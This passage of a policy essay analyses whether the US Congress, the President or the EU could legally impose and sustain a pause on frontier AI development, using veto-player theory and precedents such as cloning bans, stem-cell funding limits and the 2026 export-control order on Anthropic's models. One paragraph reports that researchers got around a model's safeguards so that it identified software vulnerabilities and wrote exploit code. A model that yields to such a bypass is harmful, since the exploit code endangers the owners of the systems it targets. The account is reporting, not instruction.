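The SAFE AI Act's delays weaken it badly. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If the President signed the bill in March 2027, CAISI's power to limit capability growth would take effect in September 2028, two months before a presidential election. Trump's officials would prepare the rules, and a new president would inherit them in January 2029. Amodei's fear in September 2026 was about the following six to twelve months, which would end at least a year before CAISI gained this power.

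Until then, the emergency power would therefore be the only way to impose a pause, and much depends on what counts as an emergency. The July FRONTIER text, also from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Under a confidential draft by Anthropic, the government could block a model only if the danger was also imminent, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Other members prefer a plain shutdown power. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House proposal under which the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down.

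Tests of this kind suit a model that is helping someone build a weapon, but they fit recursive self-improvement poorly, because it can proceed without any single generation of models posing an imminent risk. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which Whitesides backs, does address recursive self-improvement, but according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, it would track automated AI research without restricting it.

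Support for an actual halt is nonetheless growing in the Senate. Popli (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants an immediate pause on the most advanced models and on new data centres. She also proposes a joint committee on AI safety modelled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of 1946. The atomic committee is an awkward model for someone who wants restraint, because it belonged to the small group that promoted nuclear power through the 1950s and 1960s. Congress abolished it in 1977, after the group had broken up.

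### The ban that nearly everyone wanted

Human cloning offers a test of the model, because Congress came close to banning it and the obstacles are easy to see. After the public learned of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, almost no American politician defended cloning babies, but politicians disagreed about research. Some wanted to ban every use of the technique, while others wanted to let scientists clone embryos for medical research as long as nobody implanted one in a womb.

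The House passed the complete ban on human cloning by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and by 241 to 155 in February 2003. President Bush supported it, but the Senate never voted on either bill. The result was the same under a Democratic Senate in 2002 and a Republican one in 2003, as Krehbiel's model predicts. A few seats had changed hands, but the 60th senator still wanted to protect research.

The model is worse at explaining why Congress did not ban only the cloning of babies. On a single scale from no ban to a complete ban, this narrow ban lies in between. Supporters of a complete ban and supporters of research should both have preferred it to no ban, so it should have passed easily. Senators including Dianne Feinstein and Arlen Specter offered such a bill. Opponents of all cloning rejected it because it would have let laboratories create cloned embryos on condition that they later destroyed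 them, which many of these opponents thought was worse than having no law. In 2007 House leaders put a narrow ban to a vote under a procedure that required a two-thirds majority, and it failed 204 to 213.

Congress has never banned cloning babies. The FDA asserted that nobody could attempt it without the agency's permission, which made Congress's inaction easier to tolerate.

With AI, too, people who want superintelligence banned may come to see a licensing law as government approval of the race and vote against it alongside those who want no rules at all. A count of senators who are "worried about AI" would then overstate the votes for any particular bill. Like the FDA's claim, the administration's informal licensing could also make the problem look handled well enough that Congress leaves it alone.

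### What the states can do alone

States were quicker on cloning. California imposed a five-year moratorium on cloning babies in 1997 and made it permanent in 2002, and several other states passed bans of their own.

The states have also moved faster than Congress on AI. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. The laws cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, but do not stop any training run. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher Californian bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later state bills shifted from liability to transparency, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047, so the veto influenced legislation outside California too.

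California may now go further. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline safety standards, which include emergency shutdowns, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have their headquarters in California, so a restriction there would reach most frontier AI developers in the United States. But companies could easily avoid it, because much of the computing happens in other states and research staff can move to Texas more easily than to another country. A rule about which models may be sold in California would be harder to avoid, since few developers would give up the state's customers, but it would again limit release.

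On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Ballot measures bypass every veto player in the legislature, and these campaigns focused on electricity bills, water and pollution, which concern more people than superintelligence does. The measures have had little effect on frontier AI so far, because a company that cannot build in one county can build in another. If dozens of large counties did the same, construction would slow.

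Congress can override state AI rules because federal law prevails over state law. Opponents of state rules have repeatedly tried to use this power, called pre-emption. In 2025 they put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a reconciliation bill. Senators tied it to broadband money to get past the Byrd rule, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

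In June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan proposed a bargain in their draft Great American AI Act, which combined federal safety rules with a three-year override of state laws on AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far but harmful on balance because of the override. The draft also covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, so a small company with a powerful model might have escaped both federal and state rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act narrowed the override in July. A Senate draft in September brought the override back alongside a power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe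 models*.

None of the three main December bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Maloy wants Utah to be free to set its own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues regard this as a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. But pre-emption was the one thing that companies and many Republicans wanted from a federal law, just as the Security party wanted export controls in the earlier example. Without it, supporters of a pause have less to trade for the four to eleven Republican votes they need. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but think a federal standard is possible.

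The patchwork of state laws may help. If Congress does nothing, developers face a growing number of different laws, which makes a federal law more attractive to them.

### Opinion and money

Public opinion influences legislators' ideal points, and it has shifted heavily against the AI industry. In a Quinnipiac poll that Newsweek cites, 91% of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI, 74% distrusted the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. A poll for Transformer, where Hashim and colleagues write, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown.

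However, a senator can satisfy that 91% with a guardrail that falls short of a pause, such as a reporting requirement. It is also unclear how many people vote on the issue. Sanders says that AI became a major campaign issue nationwide in 2026, while Klaassen, Klonick and Smith write that it was rarely the main one. They also report that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the election. Voters with retirement savings in those companies might like a pause less once it cost them money, much as voters in 2008 turned against the drilling ban when petrol became expensive.

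Campaign money is concentrated and easy to target. Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (PACs) whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict state and federal AI rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group, Public First Action, in early 2026. Transformer's reporting suggests that AI money in the 2028 campaign will far exceed what both sides spent on the midterms. In Krehbiel's model, a donor needs to move only the few senators around the 60th place, which costs less than persuading Congress as a whole.

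The outgoing Republican representative Thomas Massie is the most pessimistic: "I don’t think Congress will ever bite the hand that feeds it." He overstates it, since the industry is now divided. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all endorsed a slowdown, and Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's former chief of staff, says he has never before seen an industry ask for regulation. But a company that asks for regulation can still shape it, as the imminence test in Anthropic's draft shows. Moderate bills face opposition too. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed to the Great American AI Act, for different reasons.

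A law that requires a license to release AI models therefore has a fair chance of passing in 2027 or 2028, but one that halts training would probably pass only after an AI disaster bad enough to persuade a dozen Republican senators or the President. After such a disaster, Congress could act within weeks, as it did on TikTok.

### How long a statute would last

Once a pause is law, the same rules make it hard to repeal. Repeal would need a majority of the House, 60 senators and the President's signature, or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. So 41 senators could block repeal even if the President and a majority of the House wanted it. If the President supported the pause and vetoed its repeal, 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain the veto.

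The filibuster would help protect a pause from repeal. Neither party has held 60 Senate seats since early 2010, and a law with strong Democratic support would probably keep 41 senators willing to block its repeal through several elections. Supporters who abolished the filibuster to pass a pause would remove its best protection, because a new president with narrow majorities in both chambers could then repeal it within months of taking office.

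But federal laws are less permanent than this suggests. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal domestic programmes from 1971 to 2003. They found that a Congress was more likely to end or shrink a programme when its party balance differed greatly from that of the Congress that created the programme. The Democratic majority of 2027 is unusually large and will probably shrink, so a pause it passed would soon face a less friendly Congress.

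A later Congress could make the pause unenforceable without repealing it. In 2017 Republicans failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, so they used a reconciliation bill to cut the penalty for going without health insurance to zero. The duty to have insurance stayed in the law but could no longer be enforced. In 2025 they did the same to the fines for carmakers that miss fuel economy standards. With 51 votes in the Senate, Congress could also cut a penalty of $1 million a day for breaking an AI pause to zero.

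A president can do more damage without any vote, by declining to enforce the law. On his first day back in office in 2025, President Trump told the Attorney General not to enforce the TikTok law, which large majorities of both parties had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld three days earlier. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores after the Justice Department assured them that they would face no penalties. Trump extended the delay several times, until a deal transferred the American business to a new joint venture a year later. Courts offer little help, because the Supreme Court has held since 1985 that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law.

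An administration could undermine an AI pause at least as easily. It could appoint a regulator who approves everything, leave the evaluators' posts empty or set CAISI's limits on capability growth so high that no company reaches them. Developers would have to decide whether to trust the administration, since a later president could still prosecute them for what they had done in the meantime. Some might hold back for that reason, though Apple and Google took a similar risk.

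This makes an override much less useful than the vote arithmetic suggests. If two-thirds of both chambers passed a pause against President Trump's wishes, his Commerce Department would be responsible for enforcing it until January 2029. The statute could last for decades but restrain nobody in the years that matter most to people who fear fast progress. Congress can reduce this danger by giving enforcement power to people the President does not appoint. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general sue for the penalties, and some of those attorneys general would be Democrats under any Republican president. For a training cap, that clause might matter more than another ten votes in the Senate.

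## The United States: a pause ordered by the President

A president can restrict AI without a new act of Congress if an existing one allows it. Congress cannot vote on every shipment of chips or every risky experiment, so many of its laws delegate such decisions to the President or an agency. The House, the Senate and the President of the day all had to agree to the law, but a later president can use the delegated power without asking either chamber, so he is the only veto player within the limits of that law.

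### One veto player, until the next one

Congress can overrule a president's order only with a new law, which he can veto. Suppose the President is at 8 on the earlier scale, and an old statute lets him order a cap at 8 where there were no limits before. Legislators above 4 prefer that cap to no limits, so 34 such senators can protect the order by upholding his veto, even if the other 66 and the entire House want to abolish it. Many statutes once let a single chamber cancel an executive decision, which was easier than passing a law, but the Supreme Court struck down this "legislative veto" in 1983.

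Once the President who issued the order leaves office, a successor at 0 can revoke the cap on her first day, and Congress could restore it only by overriding her veto. If the cap were in a statute, 41 senators could block its repeal.

American foreign aid shows how often presidents can reverse one another's decisions. In 1984 President Reagan stopped aid to foreign organisations that perform or promote abortion. Clinton lifted the restriction in 1993, Bush restored it in 2001, Obama lifted it in 2009, Trump restored it in 2017, Biden lifted it in 2021 and Trump restored it again in 2025. Each of these six reversals came within days of the president taking office.

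### What each power can reach

Export control is the most important power so far. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. Sharing the technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce can impose the requirement on a single company immediately, without public consultation, by sending it an "is-informed" letter. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) notes that Nvidia received such letters about its sales to China.

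In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) writes that an export control on an AI model would apply most naturally to its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Customers never receive the weights, so the control would mainly affect the developer's foreign employees. The Commerce Department could also try to control dangerous outputs, such as code for a cyberattack, because the rules cover information necessary to develop controlled items.

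Commerce has a weaker case for controlling all use of a model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and that a user who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the underlying technology. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that Commerce did not already have that power.

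None of this covers an American citizen who trains a model in an American data centre. Export controls could still slow development, because frontier companies depend heavily on foreign researchers, but they are a crude way to pause it. Rozenshtein warns that they could exclude some of the people needed to fix the safety problem.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is broader in some respects. It lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to cut AI companies off from foreign customers, and perhaps from foreign investors. However, the act exempts "informational materials", and one litigant has argued that AI models and their outputs qualify. The Supreme Court also ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs, so judges would probably be sceptical if a president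 claimed that it allowed him to stop domestic AI training.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 does apply inside the country. A president can use it to make companies fill defence orders first, direct scarce materials to defence and demand information from companies. President Biden used the information power in 2023 to make developers report their largest training runs. Another president might try to use the power to direct materials to move chips away from frontier training. This would be an odd use of a law that Congress wrote to increase production, and the courts have stopped presidents who exceeded the powers Congress gave them. When President Truman seized the steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months.

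The government can also attach conditions to its funding. That works well on university scientists, who depend on federal grants, but frontier AI companies mostly spend private capital. Anthropic's experience suggests that they can do without the government as a customer. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026 after a dispute over military use of its models, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. By June, investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

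A president therefore has strong powers over who may use a frontier model and no clear power to stop anyone from training one.

### Eighteen days in June

The administration began June 2026 by ruling out compulsory licences. According to the R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump had dropped a planned 90-day review of new models because industry leaders said it would slow them down relative to China. The order he signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), asks developers to give the government voluntary access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Under one clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises a licensing requirement for developing or releasing a model. Another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers,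 one of which the Commerce Department used on 12 June.

Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them, and their report reached the government.

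At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company risked criminal charges if it disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explains that it could not check its users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone worldwide, three days after their release.

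The two sides still disagree about whether the danger justified the order. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the bypass gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic said weaker models, including a Chinese one, could find the same flaws. Alex Stamos, a security expert who reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, agreed. If they are right, the danger remained after the order took two products off the market.

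The legal basis was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality, for which the law firm could find no precedent. In Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, a former government lawyer likewise considered this type of letter familiar but its breadth unprecedented.

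Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It sent senior executives to negotiate and trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and the public could use Fable again the next day.

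Under the conditions in the letter of 30 June, Anthropic had to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on procedures for future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet them or if circumstances changed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and a share of its computing power for testing.

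One customer, an American company called Legion LegalTech with staff in Canada, sued in federal court on 23 June to cancel the order but dropped the case after the models returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge decided whether using a model counts as an export.

A short restriction can easily escape court review by ending before judges rule on it. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed an arms exporter's challenge because the State Department had meanwhile stopped refusing its licences. Judges can still hear such a case if the dispute is likely to recur, but a ruling takes time. In 1995 a client of the digital rights group EFF challenged export controls on encryption software, arguing that computer code is speech. The client won before an appeals panel in 1999, and the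 government relaxed the rules in 2000, before the litigation was over.

Export controls are especially hard to challenge because Congress exempted them from the law under which judges normally review an agency's reasons. A challenger has to show that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Even so, the courts would have plenty of time to rule on a pause that lasted for years, and developers would have much more reason to sue than Anthropic had in June.

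### Requests, lists and an accord

OpenAI restricted its next model without being ordered to. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request and did not want this to become the normal procedure. The administration approved a general release on 9 July. Quartz (2026) observes that choosing customers with the government went beyond the voluntary review in the June order.

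OpenAI could have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. A president whose legal powers are doubtful can still get much of what he wants by asking, if companies believe that he might use those powers and that a court would take too long to help them. A request also gives a judge no order to strike down. Representative Trahan's complaint was "No law. No process. No oversight."

The lists remained in use after the order ended. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by mid-July the government had to approve the organisations that received Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest cybersecurity models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed this.

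In the autumn the administration moved back towards leaving developers alone. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that at the event the Vice President praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Trump also signed an executive order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*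 (2026).

Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The force has 120 days to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and define the government's responsibility (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Its report is therefore due around the start of February 2027, when the new Congress will be considering bills to turn model approval into law.

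None of these measures was an AI pause in the strict sense, because Anthropic and OpenAI remained free to train new models throughout. The June letter and the customer lists limited access to finished models, and the September accord did not limit access at all. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees came closest to restricting development, because it denied some researchers access to the company's best models, but Commerce relaxed it after two weeks.

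### Stem cells, viruses and the first AI order

Earlier presidents used delegated power to restrict research, mostly by withholding money. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. He said there were more than 60, but only about 21 turned out to be usable.

In July 2006 the Senate voted 63 to 37 for a bill to loosen the limits, which the House had approved the year before. Bush vetoed it, and the House voted 235 to 193 to override him, about 50 votes short of two-thirds. He vetoed a similar bill in 2007. His order thus survived majorities against it in both chambers, as the model predicts, but President Obama revoked it on 9 March 2009, seven weeks after taking office. He could not revoke the Dickey–Wicker amendment on embryo research, because it was in a statute.

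In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and a dangerous strain of bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. On 17 October the Obama administration paused new funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier to spread. The pause at first halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted ten. NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, once its parent department had a procedure for reviewing such experiments. Trump was president by then, but Obama's officials had written the guidance for that procedure in their last weeks in office.

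Trump ordered a new pause on 5 May 2025. It covers a wider range of dangerous research than the earlier one and is supposed to last until the government has a new policy. The White House gave itself 120 days to write one and missed the deadline. Privately funded laboratories could continue under both pauses.

The strictest provision of President Biden's AI order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share their safety test results. The order did not pause anything. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) still lists the revocation among his achievements.

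| Measure | Time to adopt | Duration | Why it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cell funding limits, 2001 | Under 7 months after Bush took office | 7 years 7 months | A new president revoked them |
| Virus research pause, 2014 | About 4 months after the first laboratory accident | 3 years 2 months | Officials finished a review procedure |
| AI order, 2023 | 7 months after the open letter on a pause | Under 15 months | A new president revoked it |
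| Virus research pause, 2025 | 15 weeks after Trump took office | Open-ended | Meant to end when a new policy replaces it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls, 2026 | 3 days after release | 18 days | Commerce and Anthropic reached a settlement |
| GPT-5.6 customer limits, 2026 | Before general release | 13 days | The administration approved the release |

The cases are few and differ from one another, and only the two virus pauses stopped research at all comparable to a training run. Still, all of these measures took effect faster than most provisions in the bills now before Congress would. Two of them ended with a change of president, both within weeks of the inauguration.

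A pause ordered by the President could also end without an election. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, and his Commerce Department dropped Biden's export rule on model weights that May. Thirteen months later, the same department imposed the broadest restriction on AI models in American history, then withdrew it in less than three weeks. The dropped rule would have created a proper export category for model weights, so the department's lawyers had to manage without one.

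### When an order outlives its author

Executive orders can nonetheless last a long time. In 1976 President Ford banned government employees from taking part in political assassination. Every president since has kept the ban, although several have read it narrowly enough to allow the targeted killing of terrorists.

An AI pause could last in the same way only if at least two presidents in a row were willing to hold back American companies. Growing public support for a slowdown makes that less far-fetched than it was in 2023. But a new president could always cite a Chinese advance or a fall in share prices as a reason to end the pause, and would need no one's permission to end it.

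A restriction can also have lasting effects because companies have adapted to it. President Ford halted the commercial reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel in 1976, and Carter extended the halt indefinitely the next year. Reagan lifted it in 1981, but the industry did not return. The owners of a large, nearly complete plant in South Carolina abandoned it in 1983. Uranium was cheap, so reprocessing made little commercial sense, and investors had learned that a president could forbid it again. In frontier AI, by contrast, investors expect enormous profits from the next generation of models, and companies would probably restart training as soon as a president let them.

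Agencies also adapt. After Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute to test models. President Trump revoked the order but kept the institute, which his administration renamed CAISI. In June 2026 CAISI tested both Anthropic's safeguards and GPT-5.6. Developers now have staff who work with government evaluators, and the companies have promised to continue this work. This is the best evidence that something ordered by a president can become permanent. But testing delays a developer by a few weeks at most, and companies that accept it may still fight a year-long pause in training.

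Courts sometimes protect people who have relied on an executive policy. The Obama administration used a memorandum to create a programme for immigrants who had arrived as children. In 2020 the Supreme Court stopped President Trump from ending it because officials had not properly considered the people who depended on it. The Court applied the law that requires agencies to justify their decisions. Export controls are exempt from that law, so a pause built on them would be about as easy to lift as to impose.

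An order therefore works best for the shorter proposals, and the President could issue one while Congress worked on a statute. It is poorly suited to a pause lasting decades, especially if other countries are supposed to match it. After the June order, Sobhan reports, some European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. If allies respond by building frontier models outside American jurisdiction, a later president's order will reach fewer developers.

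## The European Union: slow agreement and the power to withhold approval

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed the European Commission, the EU's executive, to cut off access to models on sale in the EU. The Commission did not yet have this power when the US Commerce Department cut off access to Anthropic's models that June. A cap on training runs in Europe would need a new law, and three institutions would have to agree on it.

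### Proposals, majorities and blocking minorities

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. The European Parliament, national governments or a million citizens can ask for a proposal, but the Commission may refuse. It can also withdraw a proposal, as it did in 2025 with a directive on AI liability that it no longer expected to pass. To become law, a proposal needs a majority in the Parliament, which voters elect every five years, and a qualified majority in the Council, where ministers from the 27 national governments vote.

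A qualified majority requires at least 15 states (55%) that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against. Any 13 states can therefore block a law, even the 13 smallest, which have about a tenth of the population. So can any four states with more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have about 47% but still need a fourth state, which can be as small as Malta.

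In *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCS*, Tsebelis (2005) compared this rule with its rivals soon after governments had agreed on it. The EU then had 25 members, which could split between yes and no in about 33.6 million ways. Under the Treaty of Nice, then in force, 3.6% of those splits would have passed a law. A more permissive draft would have raised the share to 22.5%, but Spain and Poland blocked it. Under the compromise that followed, which is essentially today's rule, the share was 10.1%.

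So if each government voted by tossing a coin, one proposal in ten would pass. Tsebelis points out that governments don't vote at random, and that states with similar views may form the same winning coalition repeatedly. He counted coalitions only because nobody yet knew what the new members wanted.

The model can also include the governments' preferences. Suppose four large states with 40% of the population have an ideal point of 2 on the earlier 0-to-10 scale of AI limits, the other 23 states are at 6, and the Commission and the Parliament are at 5. Starting from no limits, the four large states will accept nothing above 4, so the Commission proposes 4. The cap then stays at 4, because the four can block any tightening and the other 23 can block any loosening.

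The Commission can also protect the cap by never proposing to repeal it. Even if a new majority in the Parliament and most of the national governments wanted repeal, they might have to wait for a new Commission, whereas a new majority in the US Congress can write its own repeal bill.

### Three years for a law, seven months for a delay

| Step | AI Act | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | 21 April 2021 | 19 November 2025 |
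| Parliament's negotiating position | 14 June 2023 | 26 March 2026 |
| Deal between negotiators | 8 December 2023 | 7 May 2026 |
| Parliament's final vote | 13 March 2024 | 16 June 2026 |
| Council's final vote | 21 May 2024 | 29 June 2026 |
| In force | 1 August 2024 | 27 July 2026 |

The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing the binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. With the support of any fourth state, they could have blocked the Act. After three days of talks, the negotiators agreed on light duties for most models and stricter ones for the most powerful. The Commission could not enforce those duties until August 2026, more than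 five years after its proposal. If Amodei is right that the danger is months away, a pause adopted through the same process would come far too late.

The amendment took just over seven months, although the same institutions had to agree. It delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It delayed the high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices by 12 months, to August 2028 (ComplexDiscovery, *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*, 2026). It also banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent.

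The EU could make this change despite its many veto players because they slow a change only when they disagree about it. The Parliament's vote suggests that few members wanted to keep the old dates. The amendment passed by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), 135 of the abstentions came from three groups on the right. One of them, the European Conservatives and Reformists, had announced that it would abstain because the amendment did not simplify the rules enough, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. More than half of the votes against came from The Left, which objected to reopening the Act at all.

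The Greens objected too, complaining that the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but they welcomed the ban on sexual images, and 35 of the 46 who took part voted for the package. The ban gave them a reason to support it, roughly as export controls did for the Security party in the earlier example.

Only 7 of the 73 French members who took part voted for the deal. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that most of the French liberals and socialists abstained, while members of their groups from other countries supported it. But no single country's members are a veto player in the Parliament.

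An approaching deadline had helped bring the others together. European standards bodies were supposed to write the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. If nobody acted, the rules would start on 2 August 2026, before companies had a settled way to meet them. Hardly anyone wanted that outcome, and even a long chain of veto players can agree when the default is so unpopular. Negotiators failed to reach a deal in late April 2026 because of a dispute about regulated products, and Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes the pressure they faced as the date approached. The amendment took effect six days before the rules were due to start.

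The case therefore fits the theory, though it isn't a strong test of it. Ganghof criticised inferring what players want from how they vote, so the missed deadlines and the groups' statements before the vote are better evidence than the vote itself. The two laws also differ greatly in size, since one was a new code of 113 articles and the other mostly changed dates. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Tsebelis expects systems with many veto players to manage small changes more easily than large ones.

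The EU can act even faster in an emergency. In March 2020, when the pandemic had sharply cut air travel, it suspended the rule that airlines must use their airport slots or lose them, 17 days after the Commission proposed the change. Every government and airline wanted the suspension, however. A training cap would end the plans of France's best-known AI company, and France would need only a few allies to block the cap.

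The amendment also shows that a restriction is weakest before it takes effect. The high-risk rules had not yet started, so companies could campaign against the cost of preparing for them, and no one had come to depend on them. Legislators did not change the duties for general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025. A European pause with a long lead time would be vulnerable in the same way, as would the American SAFE AI Act.

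### Nearly six years without a new modified plant

The EU once halted a technology without passing a law to do so. Under a 1990 directive, a company that wanted to market a genetically modified plant applied to one member state, which assessed the risks. If other states objected, the application went to a committee of national officials and then, if necessary, to the Council. Approval needed a qualified majority in both. If the Council reached no decision within three months, the Commission was to approve the plant.

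In January 1997, the Commission approved a genetically modified maize over the objections of most governments. The mad cow crisis had destroyed much of the public's trust in official statements about food. Austria and Luxembourg banned the maize anyway, and the European Parliament condemned the Commission by 407 votes to 2.

After October 1998 the EU approved no new genetically modified organisms. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling genetically modified food and tracing it through the supply chain. These five held 30 of the Council's 87 votes, by the weights Tsebelis lists, and 26 were enough to block a qualified majority.

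The blocking minority worked only because the Commission also chose not to act. Once the Council's three months had run out, the Commission could have approved the plants, and the five states could not legally have stopped it. But all its members had resigned that March over a fraud scandal, and a weakened Commission had little reason to repeat the quarrel of 1997. Applications stalled, and France even withheld its signature from two kinds of oilseed rape that the Commission had already approved.

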